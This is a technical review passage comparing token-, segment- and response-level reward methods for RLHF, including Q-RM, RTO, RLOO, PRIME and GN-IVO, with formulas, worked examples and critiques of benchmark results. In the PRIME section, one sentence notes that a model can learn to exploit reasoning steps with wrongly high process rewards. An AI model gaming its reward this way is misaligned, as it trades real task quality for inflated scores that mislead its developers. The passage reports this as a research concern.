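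Designers can also limit the range of the scores. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, an early paper on such models, keeps every token's reward between 0 and 1. This prevents the network from giving one token a very large score, but also from fully penalizing a decisive error. In the Moon landing example, the rewards of "59" and "69" could differ by at most 1, so those two tokens alone could give the correct preference a predicted probability of at most 73%. If judges chose the right date 95% of the time, the network could match that rate only by giving different rewards to the identical tokens after the date.

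### Sum, average, soft maximum and soft minimum

Christiano and colleagues added up the step rewards, which suits clips of equal length. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance* points out that with positive rewards a longer response gets a higher sum even if its quality is the same, and proposes alternatives:

$$e_{\text{avg}} = \frac{C}{T}\sum_{t} r_t, \qquad e_{\text{max}} = C\,\tau \log \sum_{t} \exp(r_t/\tau)$$

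Here $C$ is the average length of the responses under comparison and $\tau$ is a temperature. The soft minimum replaces $\tau$ with $-\tau$. The paper's own example has a response of 5 tokens and another of 15, with a reward of 1 for every token. The table adds the soft rules at the paper's temperature of 2:

| Rule | 5 tokens | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Soft maximum | 42.2 | 64.2 |
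| Soft minimum | −22.2 | −44.2 |

Only the average is neutral to length. The soft minimum favors the shorter response because its formula contains a term that grows with $\log T$, although the paper describes it as unaffected by length. The soft maximum favors the longer response. These effects disappear only as the temperature approaches zero.

The rule also determines how the update from each comparison is distributed across tokens. With the sum or the average, every token in a response gets the same update, which for the average is smaller in longer responses. The soft maximum gives the highest-scoring tokens the largest updates, which makes sense if the preference depends on one good phrase. The soft minimum gives the lowest-scoring tokens the largest updates, which makes sense if the preference depends on the worst mistake. At a temperature of 2 the differences are mild. Under the soft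 maximum, a token scoring 1 gets an update at most 1.65 times as large as a token scoring 0, and under the soft minimum the reverse holds.

Averaging causes a different problem when reinforcement learning later sums the scores. A response with ten segments scoring 0.5 each has a lower average than one with four segments scoring 1 each, but a higher sum, 5 against 4. Subtracting 0.6 from every score leaves the difference between the averages unchanged but changes the sums to −1 and 1.6, reversing their order. The comparisons therefore can't establish the zero point of a unit's score, which determines whether training encourages longer responses.

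### Training on ranked samples

The 2023 method alternates between training a reward model and using its token rewards to train the language model. The language model writes several outputs for the same input, and the reward model learns from a ranking of them through the Plackett-Luce extension of Bradley-Terry. The researchers retrained the reward model during the first half of training because the language model's output keeps changing. The rankings came from automatic metrics, so these experiments don't show how well the method works with inconsistent human judges.

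In one task, the model had to write a five-token prompt that helps another model classify text. It learned to choose each token from that token's reward alone. On movie-review sentiment, its prompts gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for RLPrompt, which learns from a score for the whole prompt. The gap grew to 10.2 points for ten-token prompts and 15.7 points for twenty-token ones. This is consistent with delayed rewards being harder to learn from, but the researchers didn't tune either method for longer prompts. The token-level method's longer prompts were also less accurate than its five-token ones, and most contained many repeated words, such as "Movie".

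For news summaries, they trained on reference summaries and used the token rewards as weights, so that important words counted more. These are the averages of three ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the reference:

| Guidance | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 31.69 | 22.55 |
| Tokens, soft maximum | 31.77 | 22.85 |
| Tokens, sum | 32.37 | 23.33 |
| Tokens, soft minimum | 32.49 | 23.67 |
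| Tokens, average | 32.63 | 23.71 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the choice of rule mattered almost as much as having token rewards at all, and the soft maximum came last among the token rules. It was slightly ahead on two of the three prompt tasks, where a single keyword may largely determine how well a prompt works, but those leads were smaller than the variation between runs. The designer has to choose the rule from knowledge of the task or by trying several.

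### Q-RM

A DPO model uses the same probabilities to generate text and to score it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, argue that this distorts the rewards, since a model can assign high probability to a wrong token. Their Q-function reward model, Q-RM, separates scoring from generation. It takes the text so far and one chosen token, and outputs a score $Z(s,a)$. A softmax over the scores of all possible tokens would define what they call the discriminative policy, but they don't use this policy to generate text.

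The derivation follows the token-level derivation of DPO, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues put the discriminative policy's log-probabilities into a Bradley-Terry model that compares average token rewards. The softmax is then a problem, because it needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every step. They remove it by assuming that the best policy is almost deterministic, and replace the terms that remain with a constant $\gamma$:

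$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_t Z(s^w_t,a^w_t) - \frac{1}{T_l}\sum_t Z(s^l_t,a^l_t)\right] - \gamma\right)$$

With their settings, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, the formula gives the preferred response at least a 50% chance of winning only if its average score is at least 10 points higher than the other response's.

Chen and colleagues support the assumption by reporting an average entropy of only 0.078 for Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics problems, but open-ended writing is less predictable. The constant $\gamma$ is harder to justify. In the derivation, it contains the highest possible score at each step and a part of the prompt's soft value that does not cancel when the responses differ in length. It varies from pair to pair, and it should change sign when the two responses are swapped. A fixed $\gamma$ cannot vary or change sign, so it works as a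 margin that the preferred response has to clear.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, leaving $\beta$ aside, a token's ideal score minus the average score in that state equals its soft Q-value minus the average soft Q-value, so an advantage computed from the ideal scores would be correct. But the training loss includes only the scores of tokens that appear in the responses, and doesn't compare them with the scores of other tokens in the same state. Apart from the margin, the loss is the averaging rule applied to unrestricted token scores. The proof describes the scores of an ideal policy and doesn't show that training with this loss produces them.

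This matters because Chen and colleagues' version of PPO treats each score as a Q-value, so it subtracts the critic's estimate and the KL penalty but adds nothing for later tokens. If the score measures only the token's own reward, a token that helps set up a good ending gets no credit for it. They acknowledge a related risk, that scores trained only to rank responses may be inaccurate as absolute returns.

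### Line breaks and dollar amounts

The paper's main example is a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The DPO-derived reward gave large values to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, but not to decisive figures such as "\$7", "\$133" and the wrong "\$135". Q-RM gave a high reward to "0.05", a correct number, and penalized "\$135". DPO's loss compares the two answers, so a reward that both receive for line breaks largely cancels out, and training does little to remove it. The appendix gives more examples but does not report how often each model identifies the error.

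The training results are more informative. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from nine models and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, which gave about 45,000 pairs for GSM8K and 95,000 for MATH, a harder collection. They trained reward models from Llama-3-70B and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without a critic. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt:

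| Reward | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response model | 66.3 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO log-ratio | 68.7 | 27.4 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| Preference-grounded, average | 66.1 | 30.9 | 65.0 | 29.2 |
| Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 | 72.1 | 34.5 |

The supervised starting model solved 63.1% and 27.6%. Q-RM has a large lead in all four columns, but the PPO comparison probably exaggerates it. Chen and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per token, while RLHF typically applies no discount. A final score 50 tokens away then counts for about 0.5% of its value. This severely handicaps the whole-response model but doesn't affect Q-RM, which ignores later rewards. The discount also affects the claim that PPO with Q-RM needed 12 times fewer samples on GSM8K. The REINFORCE results don't depend on the PPO settings, and they still show Q-RM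 ahead by nearly 5 points on both collections. Q-RM also kept its lead when the reward model and the trained model both had 8 billion parameters.

The results were closer on general instructions. Models trained with PPO won 28.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons using the preference-grounded reward and 27.2% using Q-RM, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. With REINFORCE, the win rates were 29.3% using Q-RM and 26.4% using the whole-response reward model.

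Of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested on RewardBench, Q-RM was the least accurate at ranking complete responses. In the reasoning category it scored 82.2%, compared with 84.7% for the DPO reward and 87.2% for the whole-response model. Ranking accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict which reward will train the best policy. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between ranking accuracy and training results to Q-RM assigning credit to tokens more accurately, but they didn't measure this directly.

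### Segments as the unit

Tokenizers split text by frequency, and the pieces often mean little alone. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the Llama 3.1 tokens "Brit" and "redd" as examples. A reward model that reads from left to right has to score "redd" before it has processed the rest of the word. The paper's reward model instead scores short runs of tokens, which are more likely to be complete phrases.

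The segment boundaries come from the entropy of the supervised model's next-token distribution. The start of a new phrase is harder to predict than the tokens within it, so a token starts a new segment when the entropy just before it exceeds 1.75. In natural-log units, that is the uncertainty of an even choice among about six tokens.

The entropy depends on the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, not on the token it writes. In the Moon landing example, a model that gives the correct date a high probability has low entropy just before "59", so the error doesn't start a new segment. "July 1959" might be a single segment, and "July", "19" and "59" would then share its penalty equally.

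Reward training averages the segment scores, while PPO divides each score evenly among the segment's tokens and adds them up. Adding a constant to every score therefore doesn't affect reward training, but it changes the total in PPO by an amount that depends on the number of segments. Yin and colleagues correct for this by normalizing each score according to its segment's position in the response. They fit the mean and standard deviation of segment scores as linear functions of the log of relative position, then subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation.

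They compared units by training a reward model and a policy for each. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

| Unit | Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 21.20 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 | – | – |
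| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 23.84 | 26.0 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.0 | 25.11 | 30.4 |

Training with segment-level rewards gave the best result in every column of the table. Token-level rewards clearly beat a single reward for the whole response with Llama-3-8B but lost to it on Arena-Hard with Phi3-mini, so finer rewards didn't always help. Lowering the entropy cutoff to 1.5, which makes the segments shorter, also weakened the results.

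The normalization mattered more than the choice of unit. Without it, the segment model's AlpacaEval score fell from 31.05 to 19.64, well below that of a single reward. Subtracting one global mean gave only 17.34, even though it also fixes a zero point, so a segment's position seems to matter too. Yin and colleagues say they tuned all the baselines, but the difference of 3 or 4 points between units is small compared with the effect of normalization.

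When an ordinary whole-response reward model supplied the segment scores instead, the AlpacaEval score fell to 14.39 and the responses became very short, which supports training a model specifically to score segments. In one example with a repeated sentence about earthquakes, the token-level model kept rewarding words in the repetitions, while the segment-level model gave the repeated sentences low scores.

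### Boundaries where the reward changes

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, place boundaries at "pivot tokens", where the token reward changes sharply from the previous token. They justify intermediate units with an error formula. If $q_t$ is a token's true reward, $g_j$ is the reward of segment $j$, and each of the $K$ segment rewards carries noise of size $c^2$, the total error is

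$$K c^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\;\sum_{t \text{ in segment } j} (g_j - q_t)^2$$

Suppose six tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, and $c^2$ is 0.5. One reward for the whole text gives an error of 6.5, six token rewards give 3, and two segments of three tokens each give 1. The best boundaries depend on the true token rewards, but the method has to choose boundaries using the same noisy scores it is meant to improve. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring a larger change before the method switches between positive and negative segments.

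Training then skips segments whose reward has the opposite sign from that of the whole response. In the Moon landing answer, a positive score for the phrase about Neil Armstrong would keep training from making that phrase less likely. Training also skips a bad segment in a preferred response, so that segment is neither reinforced nor penalized.

The method raised win rates by about 10% and scores on standard benchmarks by 1.3% on average. But Li and colleagues trained their reward model partly on PRM800K, in which people labeled individual steps of mathematics solutions, so the results don't show what comparisons of whole responses can provide alone. Li and colleagues also give an example that is difficult to score in small units: "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". A left-to-right model that scores the first half before reading the second would penalize a true statement.

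### Prefix scores trained as forecasts

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the final score and adds a requirement for the others: each prefix score should predict the final one. With $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $\bar r$ for a score that training treats as a fixed target, the loss for each response gains two terms:

$$a_1 \sum_{k<K} (r_k - \bar r_K)^2 + a_2 \sum_{k \geq 1} (r_{k-1} - \bar r_k)^2$$

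The first pulls every prefix score toward the final score, and the second pulls each prefix score toward the next one. Squared error is smallest when the prediction is the average of its targets, so if half the training responses that begin "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 19" end with a score of 1 and half with −1, the best score for that prefix is 0. A token's credit is the change in score when it is added. *RED* also uses differences between prefix scores, but here the scores are trained for that use.

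Nikulkov tested the forecasts by comparing pairs of responses cut off halfway. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-4B picked the preferred response 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the new training raised this to 78.1%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, close to the 93.6% it reached on complete responses. DPO-style rewards were more accurate on half responses for the smallest models, but less accurate on complete responses at every size. The high accuracy on half responses may also mean that many pairs differ throughout, for example in style, rather than in one decisive error.

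In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and then partly recovered. The forecasts are approximate, and Nikulkov found errors in them that still correlated with the prefix. The forecasts also depend on who finishes the response. In reward training, that is whichever models or people wrote the dataset, so a token's credit reflects how they would have continued, though a stronger model might have recovered from the same token.

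## Reinforcement learning with DPO token rewards

A trained DPO model can give PPO a quality signal at every token, which PPO normally lacks. An ideal DPO model is already the best model for its own reward, but PPO can still help because it trains on new responses that the model generates as it improves, while DPO learns only from the fixed responses in the preference data. PPO can also combine the DPO reward with other scores. Zhong and colleagues do both in Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO).

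### The RTO reward

RTO first trains a DPO model, $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$, on the preference records and freezes it. The model that PPO will train, $\pi$, starts from the supervised model and writes a response to each prompt in a batch. RTO computes a reward for every token, PPO updates $\pi$, and the cycle repeats with new responses. For a response of $H$ tokens, the reward at token $h$ is

$$r_h = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})} + \mathbb{1}[h=H]\,\beta_3\, r(x,y)$$

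The $\beta_1$ term is the DPO reward, and the $\beta_2$ term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. The last token also receives $r(x,y)$, the score from an ordinary whole-response reward model. Zhong and colleagues include this score because it helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

In the main experiment, $\beta_1$ is 0.05, $\beta_2$ is 0.01 and $\beta_3$ is 1. Suppose that in the Moon landing example, the DPO model gives "59" a tenth of the probability that the reference model does, and $\pi$ gives it half. The DPO term is −0.115 and the penalty term is +0.007, so "59" receives a reward of −0.108 as soon as $\pi$ writes it.

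The best model for this reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2} \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta_3\, r(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

Without the whole-response score, the DPO model would already be optimal if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. With the values above, the exponent is 5, so RTO pushes the model much further than DPO in the same direction. A response that DPO made twice as likely would become 32 times as likely, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

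A comparison between RTO and PPO is also hard to interpret, because RTO both changes where the reward arrives and adds a second estimate of it. Zhong and colleagues trained the DPO model with $\beta = 0.1$, so the $\beta_1$ terms in the formula add up to half of that model's implicit reward. RTO adds this to the reward model's score, which estimates the same judge's preferences. The second estimate could improve training even if the position of the reward made no difference.

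### Results with Llama-3-8B

Zhong and colleagues started every method from the same Llama-3-8B model, fine-tuned with supervised learning, and used UltraFeedback for the preferences and prompts. RTO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.00% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.47% for PPO and 17.40% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, RTO scored 20.3, PPO 16.2 and DPO 13.2. SimPO, a preference method that doesn't use a reference model, came close to RTO on AlpacaEval 2 with 25.46% but scored 14.5 on Arena-Hard.

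With about one eighth of the data, RTO matched PPO's full-data result on AlpacaEval 2. It kept improving with more data, while PPO leveled off early. Zhong and colleagues connect this to their proof that token rewards can reduce the number of samples needed to find the best response.

PPO also used a larger reward model than RTO, with 8 billion parameters rather than 1 billion. Each method initialized its critic from its reward model, and RTO used an 8-billion-parameter DPO model as well. RTO's lead therefore doesn't come from a larger critic, but the two methods also used different whole-response scores.

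A smaller test used Pythia-2.8B and the Reddit summaries. GPT-4 chose RTO's summaries over DPO's in 61% of comparisons and over PPO's in 67%. Each figure comes from 100 comparisons, so the standard error is about 5 points. PPO was also a weak baseline here, winning only 41% of comparisons against the supervised model.

### Moving the DPO reward to the last token

Zhong and colleagues ran three variants of RTO that help separate the two changes. One delays the whole DPO reward until the last token, and another gives each sentence's share at the end of that sentence. Both keep RTO's total reward. The third, the shaping-only variant, gives every token its DPO reward but subtracts the sum of these rewards at the last token, so the total is just the reward model's score.

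| Method | DPO reward arrives | Total reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | Score (8B model) | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| Delayed | At the last token | Score + DPO | 21.09 | 13.06 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| By sentence | After each sentence | Score + DPO | 23.77 | 19.17 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| RTO | At every token | Score + DPO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
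| Shaping only | At every token | Score | 27.52 | 21.69 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

The delayed variant has the same total reward as RTO but did much worse on both benchmarks. It fell below PPO on Arena-Hard, so adding the second reward estimate at the end brought no clear benefit. The shaping-only variant, which leaves that estimate out of the total, kept nearly all of RTO's gain. These results support Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the DPO reward helps mainly through reward shaping.

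The shaping-only variant is potential-based shaping, with the running total of DPO rewards as the potential. As with prefix differences, the gain must therefore come from making values easier for the critic to learn. Zhong and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, so the credit given to early tokens in a long response depends on the critic, and a 1-billion-parameter critic may assign it badly.

The variants don't show whether the DPO reward gives credit to the right tokens. The noise test in *RED* showed that a dense reward can help even when it is imprecise, and none of these runs divides RTO's total evenly or randomly among the tokens for comparison. No run uses only the smaller model's score at the last token either, which would be the exact baseline for the shaping-only variant.

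### The whole response as one action

If the critic is the weak point, another solution is to remove it. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF should treat the whole response as one action. They see no reason to model partial responses, because the reward model scores only complete ones and each new state is just the previous text plus the chosen token.

They also question the need for a critic, which researchers introduced to reduce the noise in updates. Noise is a serious problem when a model starts from random behavior, but a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates should be less noisy. A critic's errors can also bias the updates.

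To test this, Ahmadian and colleagues lowered PPO's $\lambda$, which makes the updates rely more on the critic's estimates of later states. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. PPO's limit on the size of updates took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

Their preferred algorithm is RLOO, which samples $k$ responses to each prompt and gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage:

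$$A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. If two responses score 1.5 and −1, the tokens of the first all receive 2.5 and those of the second all receive −2.5. In the Moon landing answer, "Armstrong" would be penalized as much as "59". Over many samples, the correct name should also appear in good responses, and the undeserved penalties should largely average out.

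Ahmadian and colleagues compared this with simpler and more complex methods on Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF dialogues. GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries and the preferred dialogue responses:

| Method | Credit and baseline | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | Whole response, other samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
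| RLOO, 2 samples | Whole response, other samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | Whole response, average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token by token, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token by token, critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | No reinforcement learning | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The closest test of the one-action argument is the comparison between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient, which differ by no more than 3 points. A small gap is roughly what would be expected in theory, because with a reward at the end and no discount, the two methods have the same average update and differ only in how they reduce noise. A learned baseline for each token therefore added little in these tasks. Whether better information about individual tokens would help is untested here, because neither method had any.

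The gap between RLOO and PPO is larger, but PPO seems to have failed in at least one setting. With Llama-7B, PPO's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. A better-tuned PPO might have narrowed the gap. RLOO also learns from several responses to each prompt, so treating the response as one action doesn't explain all of its advantage over PPO.

Ahmadian and colleagues limit their claim to rewards for full responses, and say they did not explore RLOO with intermediate rewards. RTO supplies such rewards, so its results don't directly contradict theirs. But Zhong and colleagues compared RTO only with PPO and methods that skip reinforcement learning, not with RLOO. Their results show that DPO token rewards improve training with a critic, but RLOO might have achieved a similar improvement without those rewards.

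The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes REINFORCE's credit assignment as the crudest of the common methods. Coarse credit adds noise to the updates but doesn't bias their average, and the amount of noise depends on response length and the number of samples.

### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which adds token rewards to RLOO. PRIME is designed for mathematics and coding, where a program can check each answer, so it learns from numeric outcome labels rather than preferences.

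Labels for single steps are expensive, and Cui and colleagues argue that they can be ambiguous too, since a wrong step may help by ruling out a bad approach. PRIME instead builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a log-ratio reward can be trained on outcome labels alone. Its reward model is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a response is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

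which splits into one term per token, as in DPO. Training treats $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ as the probability that the answer is correct and minimizes the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label.

The trained model, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of the same supervised model, so every token reward is zero at first. In each round, the trained model writes four responses to each problem. The program checks them, and PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard. The reward model learns from the new labels and provides the token rewards for the next update.

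Each term of the cross-entropy loss contains only one response, so the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't cancel as it does in the DPO loss. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the reward model can at most double the total probability of the correct responses, because probabilities add up to 1. With PRIME's $\beta$ of 0.05, the average reward of the reference model's correct responses is then at most 0.035, which corresponds to a predicted 51% chance of being correct. The size of a reward is therefore a poor guide to correctness, but differences in reward between responses to the same problem can still be useful.

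PRIME subtracts the average token reward of the other responses from each token's reward. For each token, it then sums the results from that token to the end of the response and adds the RLOO advantage from the answer check. These tests used no KL penalty.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO using only the answer check. Both started from a supervised version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. After 240 training steps, RLOO averaged 36.9% and PRIME 41.0%. PRIME was ahead on six benchmarks and tied on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. After 592 steps, PRIME averaged 43.9%.

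PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took about 28% longer, but training was still roughly twice as fast. PRIME stayed ahead by 3.7% in longer runs and by 4.4% with 16 responses per problem. It also improved REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO.

Updating the reward model during training was important. Cui and colleagues also tried a reward model trained beforehand on 500,000 extra responses. When it wasn't updated, it was accurate at first but became less so as the language model's responses changed. Updating it helped, but a reward model that started as a plain copy of the supervised model did better. RTO keeps its DPO model frozen, so its token rewards could also become less accurate over a long run.

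### Token credit or a second outcome score

PRIME's improvement over RLOO doesn't necessarily come from better credit assignment. Let $v_t$ be the running total of the log-ratio rewards before token $t$. The rewards from $t$ to the end add up to $r_\phi(y) - v_t$. If we leave out discounting and the averages that PRIME subtracts, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - v_t$$

where $r_o(y)$ is the result of the answer check. The model has already fixed $v_t$ before it chooses token $t$, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. On average, PRIME trains the model as if every token received $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$, the answer check plus a learned score for the whole response. The division into token rewards affects only the noise.

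Cui and colleagues also tried using the running total as a baseline, which gives an advantage of $r_o(y) - v_t$, and this did much worse than PRIME. They conclude that the log-ratio works better as a reward than as a value estimate. But the two formulas differ by exactly $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token in the response. Adding it changes the total reward and offsets some of the noise in $v_t$. A run that gave every token $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$ would show whether the token rewards contribute anything further.

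Most of RTO's gain remained when Zhong and colleagues removed the DPO reward from the total, so RTO and PRIME may work for different reasons. RTO's critic must learn from distant rewards, whereas PRIME has no critic, and its learned score may help by distinguishing between responses that the answer check scores equally.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticizes PRIME because its training constrains the log-ratio only for complete responses, while reinforcement learning uses it at every token. The paper's solution is to train the log-ratio's running total to represent the value of each unfinished response. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a related problem that motivated another method, PURE. Adding up imperfect process rewards accumulates their errors, and the model can learn to exploit steps with wrongly high rewards.

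RTO and PRIME both keep a score for the whole response, which may limit this risk. *PRPO* (2026) also combines the two kinds of reward, by aligning normalized process scores with the outcome. It reports consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics. It also suggests that training on process rewards alone may cause collapse, but acknowledges that its proof of this is incomplete.

### GN-IVO

*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) builds the token-level structure into the training loss. Its method, GN-IVO, uses neither a critic nor separate token rewards. It relies on the fact that the best model's log-ratio for an unfinished response gives that response's soft value, up to a constant that depends on the prompt.

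The method samples $K$ responses to a prompt from a frozen copy of the current model, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and scores them. It then picks a random position $t$ and cuts every response there. With $\rho_i$ for the probability of the $i$-th prefix under the new model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad w_i = e^{R(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

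The unknown constant appears in every $\rho_i$, so it cancels, much as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. Prefixes that tend to lead to high rewards become more likely. Choi and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the true values up to a constant, given unlimited data and model capacity.

In the two-token example, a first token of A leads to AA half the time, so its average weight is $(e^2 + 1)/2$, or 4.19. A first token of B always has a weight of 1. The loss therefore gives A a probability of 4.19/5.19, or 81%, which is optimal.

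In practice, Choi and colleagues rescale the weights to sum to 1 within each group, because this is more stable. The proof doesn't cover this change. With groups of two, A's average weight against B would fall to 0.69, and the model would choose A only 69% of the time. The error shrinks as groups grow, which may partly explain why GN-IVO performed better with larger groups. Choi and colleagues attribute that improvement to a less noisy target.

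On mathematics, where the method splits responses into reasoning steps instead of tokens, GN-IVO usually did best. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved 62.5% of AMC 2023 problems in one attempt, compared with 60.0% for GRPO and 57.5% for RLOO. On AIME 2024, the figures were 30.0%, 26.6% and 23.3%. Both benchmarks are small, so one more correct answer can raise the score by 2.5 points on AMC or 3.3 points on AIME.

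The experiments on ordinary text are more useful for testing the one-action argument, because Choi and colleagues included a one-step version of GN-IVO that compares only complete responses. They also tested DRO, which trains a value network but treats the response as one action, and OREO, which extends DRO with a critic for each token. The table shows average rewards for helpful dialogue, Reddit summaries and prompts for an image generator:

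| Method | Unit | Qwen 1.5B, dialogue | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, prompts | Llama 3B, dialogue | Llama 3B, summaries | Llama 3B, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Response | 1.174 | 1.831 | 0.369 | 1.317 | 3.104 | 0.350 |
| OREO | Token | 0.721 | 1.633 | 0.261 | 0.881 | 2.715 | 0.291 |
| RLOO | Response | 1.120 | 2.466 | 0.319 | 1.528 | 3.181 | 0.349 |
| GRPO | Response | 1.594 | 1.151 | 0.367 | 2.013 | 2.337 | 0.358 |
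| GN-IVO, one-step | Response | 1.446 | 2.148 | 0.379 | 2.562 | 3.398 | 0.371 |
| GN-IVO | Token | 1.650 | 2.418 | 0.383 | 3.370 | 3.347 | 0.384 |

OREO did worse than DRO in every column. Choi and colleagues think this is because an accurate critic for each token is hard to train, which supports Ahmadian and colleagues' case against critics. Cui and colleagues also found that adding an ordinary critic to REINFORCE didn't help.

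But GN-IVO beat its one-step version in five of the six columns, which suggests that modeling unfinished responses can help when no critic is involved. The exception was summaries with Llama, where the two were nearly equal. Choi and colleagues point out that summaries are short, so there is less credit to assign. The one-step version also beat RLOO and GRPO in most cases, so part of GN-IVO's lead over them comes from its loss function rather than from modeling unfinished responses. The figures are the best of three runs, which can favor methods whose results vary more.

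Experiments on longer tasks provide some evidence for step rewards, but not for token rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trained models that act over several turns. Its learned step rewards improved results. Adding the same rewards to the score for the whole episode helped less, so their position mattered. The learned step rewards also worked better than the per-step penalties built into Sokoban, a visual puzzle game. Learning a reward for every token worked worse than learning one for every step, which the paper attributes to noise in very fine-grained rewards.

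## Preference losses that weight tokens differently

Reinforcement learning with token rewards requires the model to write new responses throughout training. Several methods avoid this cost by training on the same fixed comparisons as DPO while changing how much each token counts. Many of their losses have the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\sum_t w^w_t\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)} - \sum_t w^l_t\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}\right)$$

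where $w^w_t$ and $w^l_t$ are the weights of token $t$ in the preferred and rejected responses. DPO is the case in which every weight is 1. The preference records contain no weights, so each method needs a way to estimate them.

### Weights from models trained on the same comparisons

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train an ordinary DPO model. Its log-ratio reward for each token, written $\hat r_t$, then sets the weights for a second run:

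$$w^w_t = 1 + \alpha\,\hat r_t, \qquad w^l_t = 1 - \alpha\,\hat r_t$$

A token that the earlier run favored gets more weight in a preferred response and less in a rejected one. The constant $\alpha$ must be small enough to keep the weights positive.

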